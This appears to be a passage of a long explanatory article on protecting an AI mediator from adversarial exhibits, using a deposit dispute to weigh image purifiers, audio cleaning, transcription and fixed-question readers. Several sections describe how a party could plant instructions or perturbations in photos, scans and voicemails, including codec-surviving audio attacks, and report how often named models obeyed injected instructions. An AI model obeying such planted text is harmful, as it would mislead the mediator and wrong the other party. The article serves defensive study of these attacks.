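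Hong and colleagues acknowledge that an instruction may overlap with material the user needs, and erasing the instruction then removes that material too. The landlord could cause this on purpose by writing across the stain. In the voicemail, a murmur overlaps the agent's words. Silencing a span also creates a pause that the agent never made. Cutting the span out instead shortens the recording and can remove a real pause.

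### Redrawing the picture with a diffusion model

A diffusion model is a neural network that has learned to turn noise into plausible pictures, step by step. A diffusion purifier uses one to clean an existing picture. It first mixes the photo with random noise:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\;x+\sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\;\epsilon$$

Here $x$ is the photo, $\epsilon$ is random noise, and $\bar{\alpha}_t$ falls from 1 toward 0 as the noise level $t$ rises. The network then removes the noise to produce a clean-looking picture. Much of a perturbation may survive at a low noise level, but at a high one so little of the photo remains that the network fills in the missing parts with details that are likely given its training pictures.

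Researchers have tried several ways of choosing the noise level. *DiffAttack* (2023) found that longer noising made classifiers less accurate on clean pictures, and that a moderate length protected them best. *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models* (2025) introduced DiffCAP, which adds noise gradually until an image encoder gives nearly the same vector for two successive versions of the image. In *Divide and Conquer*, Pei, Lyu and colleagues (2025) objected that the usual uniform noise damages unattacked pixels. Their method uses heavier noise where the model's attention is concentrated and lighter noise elsewhere. That makes sense for recognizing objects, but when a mediator asks about a stain, the model's attention is probably on the stain, which would then get the heavier noise.

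*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compared several cleaning methods on unattacked pictures. Blur and JPEG compression left the structure mostly intact, while diffusion purifiers made larger, structured changes. The paper also found that purification seldom restores an attacked picture to its original state and more often smooths the perturbation away. Smoothing can also erase fine detail, so it is a poor choice for a photo of plaster whose cracks are in dispute.

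Lin and colleagues measured how much cleaning reduced the accuracy of the open model Qwen3-VL-8B on photographs containing text. The method by Pei and colleagues normally shrinks each picture to 256 by 256 pixels, because its diffusion model works at that size. Cleaning pictures this way cut accuracy by 35.7 percentage points. When Lin and colleagues instead cleaned the full-size picture in overlapping tiles, accuracy fell by 4.0 points. DiffCAP, also applied in tiles, caused no measurable loss.

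Lin and colleagues got the 4.0-point loss by making 20 cleaned copies of each photo and taking the model's most common answer. With single copies, the average loss was about 11 points. The noise is random, so cleaning the same photo twice gives two different pictures, which the model sometimes reads differently. A mediator who kept one working copy of the inventory would face the larger loss, and a second copy might give a different reading of the same line.

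Redrawing an image can be worthwhile as a defense against perturbations. In another test, the model had to choose one of five products on a web-shop page, and the attacker had altered the photo of a wrong product by up to 64 steps per color value. The attacker knew the model but not the purifier. With the tiled purifier, the model chose correctly on 85 percent of the pages. With JPEG compression, added noise or coarser colors, it chose correctly on at most 40 percent, at settings that reduced accuracy on clean pages no more than the purifier did. But recognizing a product is easier than judging the age of a stain, and no study seems to have measured what diffusion purifiers do to evidence of property damage.

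### Sharp digits that were wrong

Blur is visible, but a method that redraws or substitutes details can produce a sharp exhibit that is false. Office scanners were doing this long before anyone used diffusion models. In August 2013 David Kriesel, a German computer scientist, published *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents*. He had scanned a building plan that gave the areas of three rooms as 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square meters, and one scan showed all three as 14.13.

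Xerox scanners changed digits in scanned documents because of a compression method called JBIG2. To save space, the software stored one small image of a character and reused it wherever another character looked similar enough. This was not an OCR error, because the software did not try to read the text. In a table of costs that Kriesel scanned, a 6 became an 8. The wrong digits were as crisp as the correct ones, so a reader without the paper original had little reason to doubt them. Xerox at first pointed to a warning about character substitution at the lowest quality setting. Kriesel then reproduced the fault at higher settings, and Xerox released a software update.

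A diffusion purifier works differently but could make the same kind of mistake, because it draws whatever is likely. Suppose the date on the inventory reads 17 March, and someone made the 7 by altering a 1. The leftover strokes that reveal the change form an unlikely shape, so a purifier might well replace them with an ordinary 7. The model would then report the date with no sign that it had been altered.

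### Filtering and resynthesizing the voicemail

Software can clean a recording by resampling it, which removes the highest frequencies if the new rate is low enough. It can also reduce background noise by spectral gating, which estimates the usual noise level in each frequency band and mutes the band whenever the sound falls below that level. In the voicemail, gating would weaken the traffic and perhaps a planted murmur, but also quiet breaths and the trailing ends of words.

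Resynthesis alters a recording even more. EnCodec, a neural audio codec, compresses sound into a short series of vectors, replaces them with entries from fixed tables, and generates a new recording from those entries. The agent would still sound much like himself, but every sample in the file would be newly generated.

*Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025) tested all three methods on its own perturbed recordings. Resampling did little, and attacks using the original digital file still worked 70 to 100 percent of the time. Noise reduction at full strength stopped every attack played through a loudspeaker and picked up by a microphone, but 70 percent of attacks still worked when the model received the original file, as it would if a party uploaded an exhibit. EnCodec compression cut the success rate for the original file to zero at four of five settings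 and to 50 percent at the fifth. The paper warned that attackers who knew about these defenses could design around them.

*Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* (Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack designed to survive ordinary compression. A conventional perturbation tends to lie in the part of the sound that codecs discard, so the researchers changed the vectors EnCodec uses to represent the sound instead of changing the sound wave. This puts the perturbation in the part that codecs preserve. While searching for a perturbation that worked, they also repeatedly compressed the recording at random data rates with Opus, a format that messaging apps use for voice notes. Without that step, the attack never worked at the lower data rates.

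Across three target models, the attack produced the attacker's chosen words 85.5 percent of the time on average after Opus compression at moderate rates. An attack that altered the sound wave, prepared with the same repeated compression, had a success rate of no more than 26 percent. The new attack also survived MP3 compression, which the researchers had not used when developing it, with success rates of up to 100 percent. AAC, another common format, protected recordings of speech considerably better than music.

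In one of Roh and colleagues' scenarios, which resembles a mediator's task, a model listens to a job interview and recommends whether to advance the candidate. The attack makes it give a strong recommendation whatever the candidate said. A tenant could similarly try to make a mediator's audio model find that the agent had released her from paying, whatever was said in her voicemail. She would need the model's weights, as Roh and colleagues had for theirs, but converting the voicemail to MP3 would not reliably stop the attack.

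### What the three exhibits would lose

The table matches details that might matter in the deposit case with the methods likely to remove or falsify them. Most of the matches are inferences from how the methods work, because few studies have tested such details directly.

| Detail | Why a mediator may need it | Methods that put it at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Photo: hairline crack under the stain | May point to a leak instead of careless use | Downscaling, blur, low-quality JPEG, noise, diffusion |
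| Photo: color and edge of the stain | May help to date the stain | Blur, low-quality JPEG, noise, diffusion |
| Photo: date stored in the file | Places the photo before or after the tenancy | Any method whose software doesn't copy the data |
| Inventory: faint pencil note | May record that the mark was already there | Downscaling, blur, low-quality JPEG, noise, deletion of text |
| Inventory: altered digit | May reveal a forged date or amount | Diffusion, compression that substitutes characters, blur |
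| Voicemail: a pause | May show reluctance or a change of subject | Cutting out a span; silencing one can create a false pause |
| Voicemail: tone | Separates a promise from a joke | Noise, noise reduction, resynthesis |
| Voicemail: traffic noise | May show where the agent was when he called | Noise reduction, resynthesis |
| Any exhibit: traces of editing | Show whether the file is genuine | Nearly every method |

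The last row deserves the most caution. Forensic examiners look for faint traces, such as the noise pattern of a particular camera sensor, signs that someone saved a JPEG twice, or a break in the hum that mains electricity leaves in a recording. These traces are as weak as a perturbation, so a method strong enough to remove one will often remove the other. Cleaning is also an edit, so it can add new traces. If the tenant claims that the landlord retouched his photo, a model that sees only the working copy has little basis for judging the claim.

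Erasing a known region destroys the least in most rows of the table, if the instruction lies away from the evidence. Light re-encoding also preserves most details, but it is the least effective method for stopping a written instruction.

### When the attacker prepares for the cleaning

Given the track record of purifiers, a good first result is weak evidence that one is robust. *Keep It Real* (2025) notes that defenses not tested with strong, tailored attacks often turn out weaker than claimed, and *FlowPure* (2025) says researchers have "frequently overestimated" the robustness of diffusion purifiers in particular.

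These purifiers may be worse at removing perturbations than their name suggests. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) gave the attacker the purifier's random choices as well as its weights. Most of the protection came from the randomness, which keeps the attacker from knowing which changes would work. Once the attacker could predict those choices, the purifiers were poor at removing a perturbation.

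DiffBreak, an attack from 2025, exploits another weakness by using broad, gentle variations instead of fine grain. These look natural enough that a diffusion model doesn't remove them. *TARO* (2026) tested the attack against two standard purifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories, and accuracy fell to 0.0 percent with both. TARO's own purifier held up considerably better. On the landlord's photo, such a perturbation might look like uneven light on the plaster.

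Other purifiers from 2026 also report progress. *NADD* (2026) claims a record for ImageNet, a large collection of ordinary photographs, with 44.23 percent of pictures classified correctly under a white-box attack, so more than half were still misclassified. *PurSAMERE* (2026) reports 69.08 percent on CIFAR-10, up from an earlier best of 39.16 percent. Its attacker knew the whole defense, including the random numbers, but used an approximation to work out which changes would pass through the purifier. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* found that a common form of this approximation works badly against diffusion purifiers. It is unclear whether this inflated PurSAMERE's score, but a stronger attack could lower it.

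Simple cleaning methods also become less effective when attackers prepare for them. Lin and colleagues cite an earlier study of shopping agents in which JPEG compression cut an attack's success rate on Qwen3-VL from 93.3 to 21.6 percent. When the attackers included the compression in their search, the rate rose to 53.3 percent. In Lin and colleagues' own tests, a perturbation prepared for a wider range of JPEG qualities lowered the model's accuracy with the same compression from 70.6 to 58.5 percent.

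Most of these attackers had the model's weights, and many also had the purifier's. A landlord attacking a commercial service has neither, and a perturbation that already transfers poorly between models may not also survive an unknown cleaning step. A written instruction needs much less preparation. The landlord can halve the resolution of his photo, check whether the words are still legible, and use a thicker pen if they are not.

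## Can a transcript or description replace the exhibit?

A mediator can give the model only a transcript or description of an exhibit, instead of cleaning the exhibit itself. One system, the reader, turns the photo, scan or recording into text. The reader may be an OCR program, a speech recognizer or a multimodal model that writes a description. Another system, the assessor, weighs the dispute and receives only the reader's text. The mediator keeps the original and can check it at any time.

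Replacing a typed letter with a transcript or description loses little. It loses more in the deposit case, which may depend on a faint pencil note or on how the agent sounded. The replacement also stops only some attacks.

### What text blocks and what it lets through

An assessor that reads only text receives no pixels or sound samples, so a perturbation computed against it has no effect. People can also check the text. If an OCR program picks up pale letters on pale plaster, they appear in the transcript as ordinary type, which the mediator and the tenant can both read.

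An accurate transcript includes any instruction embedded in the exhibit. The assessor then receives that instruction as typed text, which models follow more readily than writing in a picture. Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Render Before Reading*, using documents that a user uploads with questions about their content. With fixed wordings of the instruction, Gemini 3.1 Pro called the attacker's tool in 98 percent of cases when the document arrived as typed text and in 55 percent when it arrived as a picture. Claude Opus 4.7 called it in 5 percent of cases with typed text and 0 percent with a picture, and GPT-5.5 never called it.

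Transcribing the inventory would therefore probably increase the danger with Gemini 3.1 Pro and change little with the other two, at least if the landlord doesn't search for better wording. A service could undo some of that increase by turning the transcript back into a clean image of typed text, as *Render Before Reading* proposes.

### The reader is a target too

An attacker who expects a model to transcribe or describe the exhibit can target that model. CoTTA, a perturbation method by Ding and colleagues, can replace the captions that some commercial models produce, and attacks on speech recognizers can change a transcript or leave it empty.

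False descriptions are more worrying here than instructions. An instruction works only if the reader writes it down and the assessor then obeys it. If the landlord's photo makes the reader describe an old, dry stain as fresh, the attack needs no second step, because the assessor has no picture to compare with the description.

Some newer speech recognizers contain a language model and may carry out a spoken command instead of transcribing it. *Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR* (2026) lists this among the ways such recognizers stray from the recording, along with translating the speech, repeating a phrase over and over, and dropping most of the words. Its test sets include commands spoken aloud and commands typed into the recognizer's prompt. The sets consist of examples selected for each failure and each recognizer, so they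 don't show how often each failure happens.

The mediator can limit the damage by withholding software tools, confidential messages and other exhibits from the reader, which needs none of them. An instruction in the landlord's photo could then make the reader write something false about the photo, but it could not make it reveal the lowest sum the tenant would accept, because the reader never received that figure.

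### A test that left the image in place

Chen and colleagues tried three versions of OCR against their attack scans. GPT-5-mini extracted the text from each scan. The model under attack then received the user's question, the extracted text and the original image. The table shows the percentage of cases in which it still made the attacker's tool call:

| Defense | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
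|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 47 | 85 |
| Filtered text | 38 | 19 | 46 |
| Filtered text and a warning | 32 | 3 | 16 |
| Unfiltered text between warnings | 21 | 6 | 5 |

For the filtered versions, GPT-5-mini also looked for injected instructions and left out any it found. The added warning told the model under attack to ignore instructions that appeared only in the image. In the last version, GPT-5-mini left everything in, and a sentence before and after the text labeled the data as untrusted.

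Filtering alone did worst on all three models, so the warnings probably helped more than the filter did. The filter removed the instruction only from the extracted text, so the model could still read it in the image and follow it.

For the same reason, this did not test full replacement. Without the image, an attack on filtered text could succeed only if GPT-5-mini missed the instruction. With unfiltered text, success would depend on whether the model obeyed a typed instruction between two warnings. The table doesn't show either rate. Chen and colleagues also prepared their images against models without these defenses, so a party who expected OCR might succeed more often.

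### Misread handwriting

Multimodal models also make mistakes when nobody is attacking them. The best model scores 96 percent on OmniDocBench, a common test of printed documents, but handwriting is much harder. For *WildHandBench*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 500 handwritten documents, including letters, medical records and business papers, and had 18 models and a group of people transcribe them. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest among the models, at 71.9 percent, and the people scored 77.1 percent.

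Those scores combine separate measures for running text, tables and formulas, so they are not the share of words read correctly. Two-thirds of the documents are in simplified Chinese, and all the human participants were native Chinese speakers, so the results are only a rough guide to an English inventory.

In running text, Gemini 3.1 Pro made fewer errors than the people did, partly because it followed the required format more closely. Claude Opus 4.8 made more than twice as many errors as Gemini. But an inventory is usually a table, and the people did much better on tables, scoring 74.8 percent to Gemini's 60.4 percent on a measure of how closely the transcribed table matches the original in layout and content. The collection has only about 80 tables, so small differences between models mean little, but this gap is large.

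The researchers also measured how often a mistake replaced the actual writing with something more predictable. They called this the prior-driven error rate:

$$\text{PDE}=\frac{\sum_i \mathbb{1}[\text{ppl}(m_i)<\text{ppl}(g_i)]\;|m_i|}{\sum_i |m_i|}$$

Here $m_i$ is a wrong passage in the transcript, $|m_i|$ is its length, and $g_i$ is the correct passage. Perplexity, written ppl, measures how improbable a passage is under a separate language model. The bracketed term equals 1 if the wrong passage is more probable than the correct one and 0 otherwise. Text that matches nothing on the page always counts as predictable.

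By this measure, 63 to 91 percent of the models' errors were predictable text, compared with 49 percent of the people's. These overall figures exaggerate the difference, because almost every model error in a formula counts as predictable text, probably because of the notation. The rates were close in running text, at 71 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 67 percent for the people, but in tables they were 67 and 34 percent.

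The human transcript of one medical note had question marks where the handwriting was illegible. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a complete diagnosis, but two of the three conditions were wrong. It also named two medicines where the doctor had only advised the patient to keep taking the medication.

Suppose the pencil note on the inventory reads "mark by window". A model that can't read it might transcribe it as "good condition", because that phrase often appears next to "walls" in an inventory. The assessor would then conclude that the wall was clean when the tenant moved in, and the landlord could win his £600 even though he hadn't planted anything in the evidence.

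The reader must also attach the note to the right word. *METATR* (2026), a multilingual text recognition test, reports in its review of earlier work that general models are competitive on modern English handwriting. On historical documents, however, the best commercial model reached only 80.9 percent, and most models still invented text and put passages in the wrong order. If the reader copies "mark by window" correctly but attaches it to "ceiling", the transcript misrepresents the exhibit even though every word is correct.

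The six highest-scoring systems on WildHandBench were all general models, which may be easier to hijack than a narrow OCR program. If a mediator chose the most accurate system to read the inventory, it would therefore also be one that can follow instructions in it.

### Sentences that nobody spoke

Speech recognizers sometimes add words that are not in the recording. For *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues ran 13,140 interview clips, averaging about ten seconds, through OpenAI's Whisper in spring 2023. About 1.4 percent of the transcripts contained invented phrases or sentences. Of these, 38 percent were harmful, for example because they described violence or made up names, relationships or illnesses. When one speaker said a few words about bread and peanut butter, Whisper added a line from a recipe about softened butter.

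Many of the speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often causes long pauses. Whisper invented text in 1.7 percent of their clips and 1.2 percent of the other speakers' clips. It was more likely to do so when a recording had longer stretches without speech. The agent's voicemail has similar stretches, with traffic noise and perhaps some pauses.

In December 2023, Koenecke and colleagues retested the 187 clips for which Whisper had invented text, and it still did so for 12 of them. Services from five other companies invented nothing for these clips, and the researchers concluded that the problem was then specific to OpenAI. But they had chosen clips on which Whisper had failed, which gave its competitors an advantage.

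Later evidence shows that other recognizers invent text too. In *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) had people check transcripts of 3,611 clips from companies' earnings calls, produced by seven recognizers, three of them from Nvidia. Each recognizer invented text in between 21 and 44 percent of the clips. The researchers chose clips on which the recognizers disagreed most, so these rates don't represent everyday use.

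Most of the phrases that the recognizers invented in the earnings calls were short. On average, a recognizer's ten most common invented phrases made up 55 percent of its inventions, and "okay", "good" and "yes" were among the most common overall. A stray "okay" rarely matters in an earnings call, but if a recognizer adds one to the transcript of a voicemail that may or may not release a tenant from paying, a mediator could mistake it for agreement.

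Whisper also writes text when nobody is speaking. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) found that one version did so for 40.3 percent of recordings without speech, according to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026). The 2025 study also listed text that Whisper often invents, so that software could remove it from transcripts. The list includes simple acknowledgments, so such a filter could also delete a real "okay" from the voicemail.

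These faults still matter because, according to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), most production systems use Whisper, and developers have trained other recognizers on its transcripts. Some newer recognizers may do far better. *NIM4-ASR* (2026), written by the developers of a new recognizer, reports invented text in 0.007 percent of English samples for their own system and 0.014 percent for three others. Those figures come from standard test recordings, which may be easier to transcribe than a voicemail left beside a busy road.

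The difference is largest for long recordings. If each of the 360 ten-second clips in an hour independently has a 1.4 percent chance of containing invented text, the chance that at least one does is $1-0.986^{360}$, or over 99 percent. At 0.014 percent per clip, it is about 5 percent. For a 30-second voicemail, the corresponding chances are about 4 percent and 0.04 percent. In *Does Whisper understand Swiss German?* (2024), 4 of 16 transcripts of whole conversations contained invented text. In one of them, a woman was describing her mother's death, and Whisper added a sentence about a beloved wife.

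An easy way to check for invented sentences is to run the recording through the recognizer twice, because they often differ from one run to the next. Koenecke and colleagues found their cases this way. The check misses inventions that appear in both runs, as a short "okay" may well do.

Asking a language model to find the inventions works poorly. In tests by Barański and colleagues, GPT-4o mini found 63 percent of them, but 70 percent of its alarms were false, even though it had the correct text for comparison, which a mediator would not have. *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (2026) reports that even with a newer model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, and more detailed prompts, language models still did worse than a simple classifier based on text statistics.

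### What an accurate transcript leaves out

Many speech-to-text services tidy what people say. *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them in October 2023. Most dropped half-spoken words and fillers such as "um" by default, and Whisper sometimes dropped repeated words too. The people with aphasia consulted for the study preferred the tidiest version because it came closest to what they had meant. In a dispute, though, tidying can remove evidence. If the agent says "I, um, I can't... don't worry about the wall", a transcript that reads "don't worry about the wall" makes a hesitant remark look firm.

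The usual measure of accuracy would not reveal the problem. The word error rate is

$$\text{WER}=\frac{S+I+D}{N}$$

where $S$, $I$ and $D$ count the words that the recognizer replaced, inserted and deleted, and $N$ is the number of words in the correct transcript. Mei and colleagues found rates of 6 to 9 percent for speakers without aphasia and 12 to 17 percent for speakers with it. Before comparing the texts, they removed fillers and repetitions from both, so the rates do not count lost hesitations as errors. The measure also gives every word equal weight. In "don't worry about the wall", writing "do" for "don't" counts as one error in five words, and so does writing "a" for "the".

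A transcript also loses information when people talk over each other, because it puts their words in a single sequence. If a colleague beside the agent says "not that wall" while the agent is speaking, the recognizer may drop the remark or attribute it to the agent. HALAS excluded clips with several people speaking at once, so its figures don't cover this problem. The transcript also omits the traffic noise.

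An audio model could add notes about tone and background sounds, but the assessor would then have to rely on another model's output without hearing the recording. Such notes can also be false. For example, Whisper has produced false applause markers for recordings without speech.

### Fixed questions with short answers

The reader doesn't have to write freely. The mediator can give it a fixed list of questions, each with a few permitted answers. Ordinary software rejects any other answer and passes the permitted ones to the assessor in standard sentences. For the deposit case, the list might look like this:

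| Exhibit | Question | Permitted answers |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Is there a pencil note on the "walls" line? | Yes, no, cannot tell |
| Inventory | Does it mention a mark, stain or damage? | Yes, no, cannot tell |
| Inventory | Does any writing on that line look altered? | Yes, no, cannot tell |
| Voicemail | Does the speaker mention a wall? | Yes, no, cannot tell |
| Voicemail | Does he tell the listener not to worry about it? | Yes, no, cannot tell |
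| Voicemail | How does he sound when he mentions it? | Serious, joking, cannot tell |

The inventory questions allow only 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 different reports. The mediator can read all of them in advance, and none contains an instruction. If the landlord had penciled an instruction beside "walls", a free transcription would copy it, but the fixed questions would keep it from reaching the assessor.

An embedded instruction could still change the answers. If it makes the reader report that the note mentions no damage, the assessor receives a false fact in an ordinary sentence. A perturbation may also be well suited to producing short fixed answers, since CoTTA often forced them on some commercial models.

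Asking about the same fact in several ways should help detect perturbations, because the images made by Bailey and colleagues caused models to output a fixed sentence far more reliably than to answer consistently with a false fact. A written instruction is harder to catch this way, because it can state the false fact and the model can then work out a matching answer to each question.

Fixed questions also lose details nobody thought to ask about. A free transcription of "mark by window" would let the assessor compare the mark's position with the stain in the photo, but the table would record only that the note mentions a mark. The mediator could add a question about the mark's position, but only if they already knew it mattered.

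A free-form transcript of the voicemail preserves the agent's wording, so the assessor could consider whether "don't worry about the wall" meant that the tenant would not have to pay or only that she need not clean it yet. The fixed questions lose that ambiguity but can preserve something about the tone if an audio model answers them. The answer about tone would be unreliable, though, because some audio models often misjudge emotion even in clean recordings.

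The wording of the questions matters too. *Audio Hallucination Attacks* (2026) found that leading audio models, including Gemini 3 Pro, were highly vulnerable to misleading questions and to false cues in the sound. The question "How does the agent release the tenant from paying?" presupposes that he does. A neutral list would start with whether he mentions payment at all. Both parties could comment on the wording before the reader receives the voicemail.

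The reader needs to be allowed to answer "cannot tell", or it will have to guess at faint pencil and muffled words. Even with that option it may guess, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did with the diagnosis. In the deposit case, the mediator can check the answers by looking at one line of the inventory and playing a short message. With hundreds of pages and hours of calls, checking every answer is impractical, and a confident wrong answer gives the mediator no reason to check it.

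## Is there a limit that no cleaning method can pass?

There is a limit on how much evidence can survive cleaning that has to work against every possible attack. Removing the instructions is always possible if the evidence doesn't have to survive, because a mediator can give the model a blank page in place of every exhibit. The three arguments that bear on this limit concern small changes to pictures, the theory of hidden messages, and evidence that consists of instructions.

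### A chain of small changes

Suppose a mediator wants a cleaner that no perturbation can influence. If $g(x)$ is the working copy that the cleaner makes from the photo $x$, the requirement is

$$g(x)=g(x')\quad\text{whenever}\quad |x_j-x'_j|\le 8\ \text{ for every color value } j$$

Software can turn a photo of the stained wall into a photo of the same wall without the stain in 32 steps. No color value has to change by more than eight in a single step, because 255/32 is just under 8. The cleaner's output has to stay the same at every step, so it is the same for both photos. A chain like this links any two photos of equal size, so the cleaner would have to return the same working copy for every photo of that size.

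In *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, Izza and Marques-Silva (2023) prove a matching result for classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. A classifier is stable at every point only if it gives every input the same answer. They conclude that efforts to certify robustness are futile.

Their proof assumes that inputs vary continuously and that every possible input counts. The first assumption matters little here, because even though color values are whole numbers, the chain works as long as the permitted change is at least one step. The second is reasonable in the deposit case, because the pictures between a stained wall and a clean one show the same stain getting fainter, and any of them could be a real photo. In general it looks easier to challenge than the first, since most combinations of pixel values look like static and no party would file them.

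The weakest point in the argument is its requirement that a cleaner give identical outputs for similar photos. A cleaner only needs to give outputs that contain no instructions. The 27 possible reports on the inventory from the previous section all meet that condition, even though a small change to the scan could turn one report into another. So the argument shows that any cleaner can be influenced, but it doesn't rule out a cleaner that blocks every instruction.

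A false report can still decide a case, so it matters how far a system can resist such changes. In *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) accept that no useful classifier is stable everywhere and add an extra answer, "cannot certify". Their system gives a normal answer only if no permitted change could close the gap between its top score and the others. As the stain fades, the answer must therefore pass through "cannot certify" between "stain" and "no stain".

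Leino and colleagues prove that two inputs with different certified answers must differ by more than twice the permitted change. Suppose a pencil stroke on the inventory is 15 steps darker than the paper, and an attacker can change each color value by up to eight steps. He could lighten the stroke by eight steps, or darken blank paper by seven in the same shape, and the two scans would be identical. Neither software nor a person could tell from the scan which page had the note. The earlier half-millimeter crack is safe at full size, but after two halvings it is only 10 steps darker than the plaster, so no method can certify it against the same attacker.

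Answering "cannot certify" more often also worsens performance when nobody attacks. *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (2021) proves that a classifier that can abstain becomes more robust only by performing worse on ordinary inputs. On the MNIST set of handwritten digits, the system built by Leino and colleagues gave a correct and certified answer for 63 percent of the digits, which was then the best result by several points. The certificates covered changes up to the equivalent of turning two or three of a digit's 784 pixels from black to white. The test used single digits and a small network, which are far simpler than an inventory and a mediator's model.

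### What it costs to erase every hidden message

The theory of information hiding deals with how much information someone can send inside a file that an opponent will alter. *Information-theoretic analysis of information hiding* (Moulin and O'Sullivan, 2003) treats this as a game in which a hider changes a file slightly to embed a message, an opponent changes it again to destroy the message, and a receiver tries to read what remains. The paper's term for the opponent is "attacker", because the theory was developed for copyright marks. In a dispute, the landlord is the hider and the mediator's cleaning method is the opponent.

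Cohen and Lapidoth, in *The Gaussian Watermarking Game*, parts of which they presented in 2000, solve the game for files whose values vary independently around an average and follow a bell curve. Let $\sigma_u$ be the typical size of that variation. The hider's budget $D_1$ and the cleaner's budget $D_2$ are limits on the average squared change per value. The amount of information that can get through falls to zero only if

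$$D_2\;\ge\;\sigma_u^2+D_1+2\sigma_u\sqrt{D_1}\;=\;(\sigma_u+\sqrt{D_1})^2$$

The right-hand side is also the largest change that can result from replacing the hider's whole file with one flat, average color. A cleaner allowed to change the file enough to erase every hidden message is therefore also allowed to change it enough to blank the exhibit.

Suppose the color values in the landlord's photo typically vary by 40 steps around their average, and he changes them by 8 steps. The cleaner needs a budget of $(40+8)^2=2{,}304$, which is a typical change of 48 steps, more than the picture's own variation of 40.

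For smaller budgets, Cohen (2001), in *Information Theoretic Analysis of Watermarking Systems*, gives the capacity, meaning the number of bits per value that the hider can reliably get through:

$$C=\max_A\;\tfrac12\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{D_1}{D_2}\left(1-\frac{D_2}{A}\right)\left(1-\frac{(A-\sigma_u^2-D_1)^2}{4D_1\sigma_u^2}\right)\right)$$

Here $A$ is the average squared value of the file after the hider has changed it, measured from the average color. The hider picks the $A$ that suits him best, within the range his budget allows. For the 338,688 color values in a photo of 336 by 336 pixels, at eight bits per character, the formula gives:

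| Cleaner's typical change | Bits per color value | Characters in the whole photo |
|---|---|---|
| 8 steps | 0.486 | about 20,600 |
| 16 steps | 0.139 | about 5,900 |
| 32 steps | 0.018 | about 780 |
| 45 steps | 0.0006 | about 24 |
| 48 steps | 0 | 0 |

These figures are upper limits, because Cohen and Lapidoth prove that the bell curve is the best case for the hider. A real photo leaves less room because its neighboring pixels are similar. Even so, a cleaner that changes the photo four times as much as the landlord did could leave room for a long paragraph.

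A cleaner that can only add noise never erases everything, because the capacity, $\tfrac12\log_2(1+D_1/D_2)$, is always above zero. At 48 steps, it leaves room for about 840 characters. The best cleaner in this theory also reduces the contrast, much as good lossy compression would. With a budget of 16 steps, it lowers the contrast by about 15 percent and adds noise of about 15 steps.

The hider can also increase the distortion that blanking causes. Moulin and O'Sullivan initially put the threshold at $\sigma_u^2+D_1$, or about 41 steps in this example. Cohen and Lapidoth point out that the hider does better by raising the file's overall contrast, and Moulin and O'Sullivan later revised their result to agree.

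All this assumes that the cleaner must stay within its budget on every file. If it only has to do so on average, the capacity falls to zero, because the cleaner can blank a few files at random and the landlord can't be sure that his instruction will get through. But this would give the tenant little protection. With an average budget of 16 steps, the cleaner could blank at least one photo in nine and leave the rest alone, so up to eight in nine would reach the model with the instruction intact. The same pattern could lie behind a cleaning service's average loss figure.

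### Why the mediator's model is a different receiver

The receiver in this theory shares a secret key with the hider and has a decoder built to find the hidden messages. The mediator's model has neither, and responds only to patterns that its training happened to make effective. The 5,900 characters in the table are therefore the length of message that the landlord's accomplice could extract, and the model might follow none of it. A cleaner that reaches the threshold is safe against any receiver, but an instruction may stop working long before that, as many perturbations did in the cleaning tests described earlier.

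The theory also deals with very long files and messages, and Cohen asks whether capacity means much when there is only a fixed message to embed. The landlord needs to embed only one sentence. *One-Shot Information Hiding and Compound Wiretap Channels* (2026) develops a version for a single message and recovers the older capacity from it, but its receiver is still a decoder designed for the task.

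A more serious problem for disputes is that average squared change is a poor measure of evidence. A crack one pixel wide, 300 pixels long and 40 steps darker than the plaster adds only $300\times 40^2/112{,}896\approx 4.3$ to the average, so a cleaner with a budget of about two steps could delete it. The measure also doesn't distinguish hidden messages from plain ones. Letters that anyone could read, 80 steps darker than the wall and covering one percent of the photo, would use exactly the landlord's budget of $8^2=64$. Cohen acknowledges that squared error doesn't match human perception, and that it counts a picture shifted slightly to one side as very different from the original.

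Two papers from 2023 seem to offer cleaners more hope, since both prove that hidden marks are removable. *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI* (2023) analyzes a method that, like a diffusion purifier, adds noise to a picture and rebuilds it. The proof limits how well any detector can then find the mark. For noise added directly to the pixels, a detector with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent must miss at least

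$$\Phi\!\left(1.645-\frac{\Delta}{\sigma}\right)$$

of the marks. Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative bell curve, $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise in each value, and $\Delta$ is the size of the hidden change over the whole picture, calculated as the square root of the sum of its squares. If $\sigma$ equals $\Delta$, the detector misses at least 74 percent.

That guarantee works well for a small mark but not for the landlord's perturbation, which changes each of 338,688 values by eight steps, so $\Delta=8\sqrt{338{,}688}\approx 4{,}656$. Noise of that strength in every value would be 18 times the range from black to white. The method can instead add noise to a compressed representation of the picture, and it needs less noise if the compression also shrinks the hidden change. That shrinkage would have to be measured for a given perturbation.

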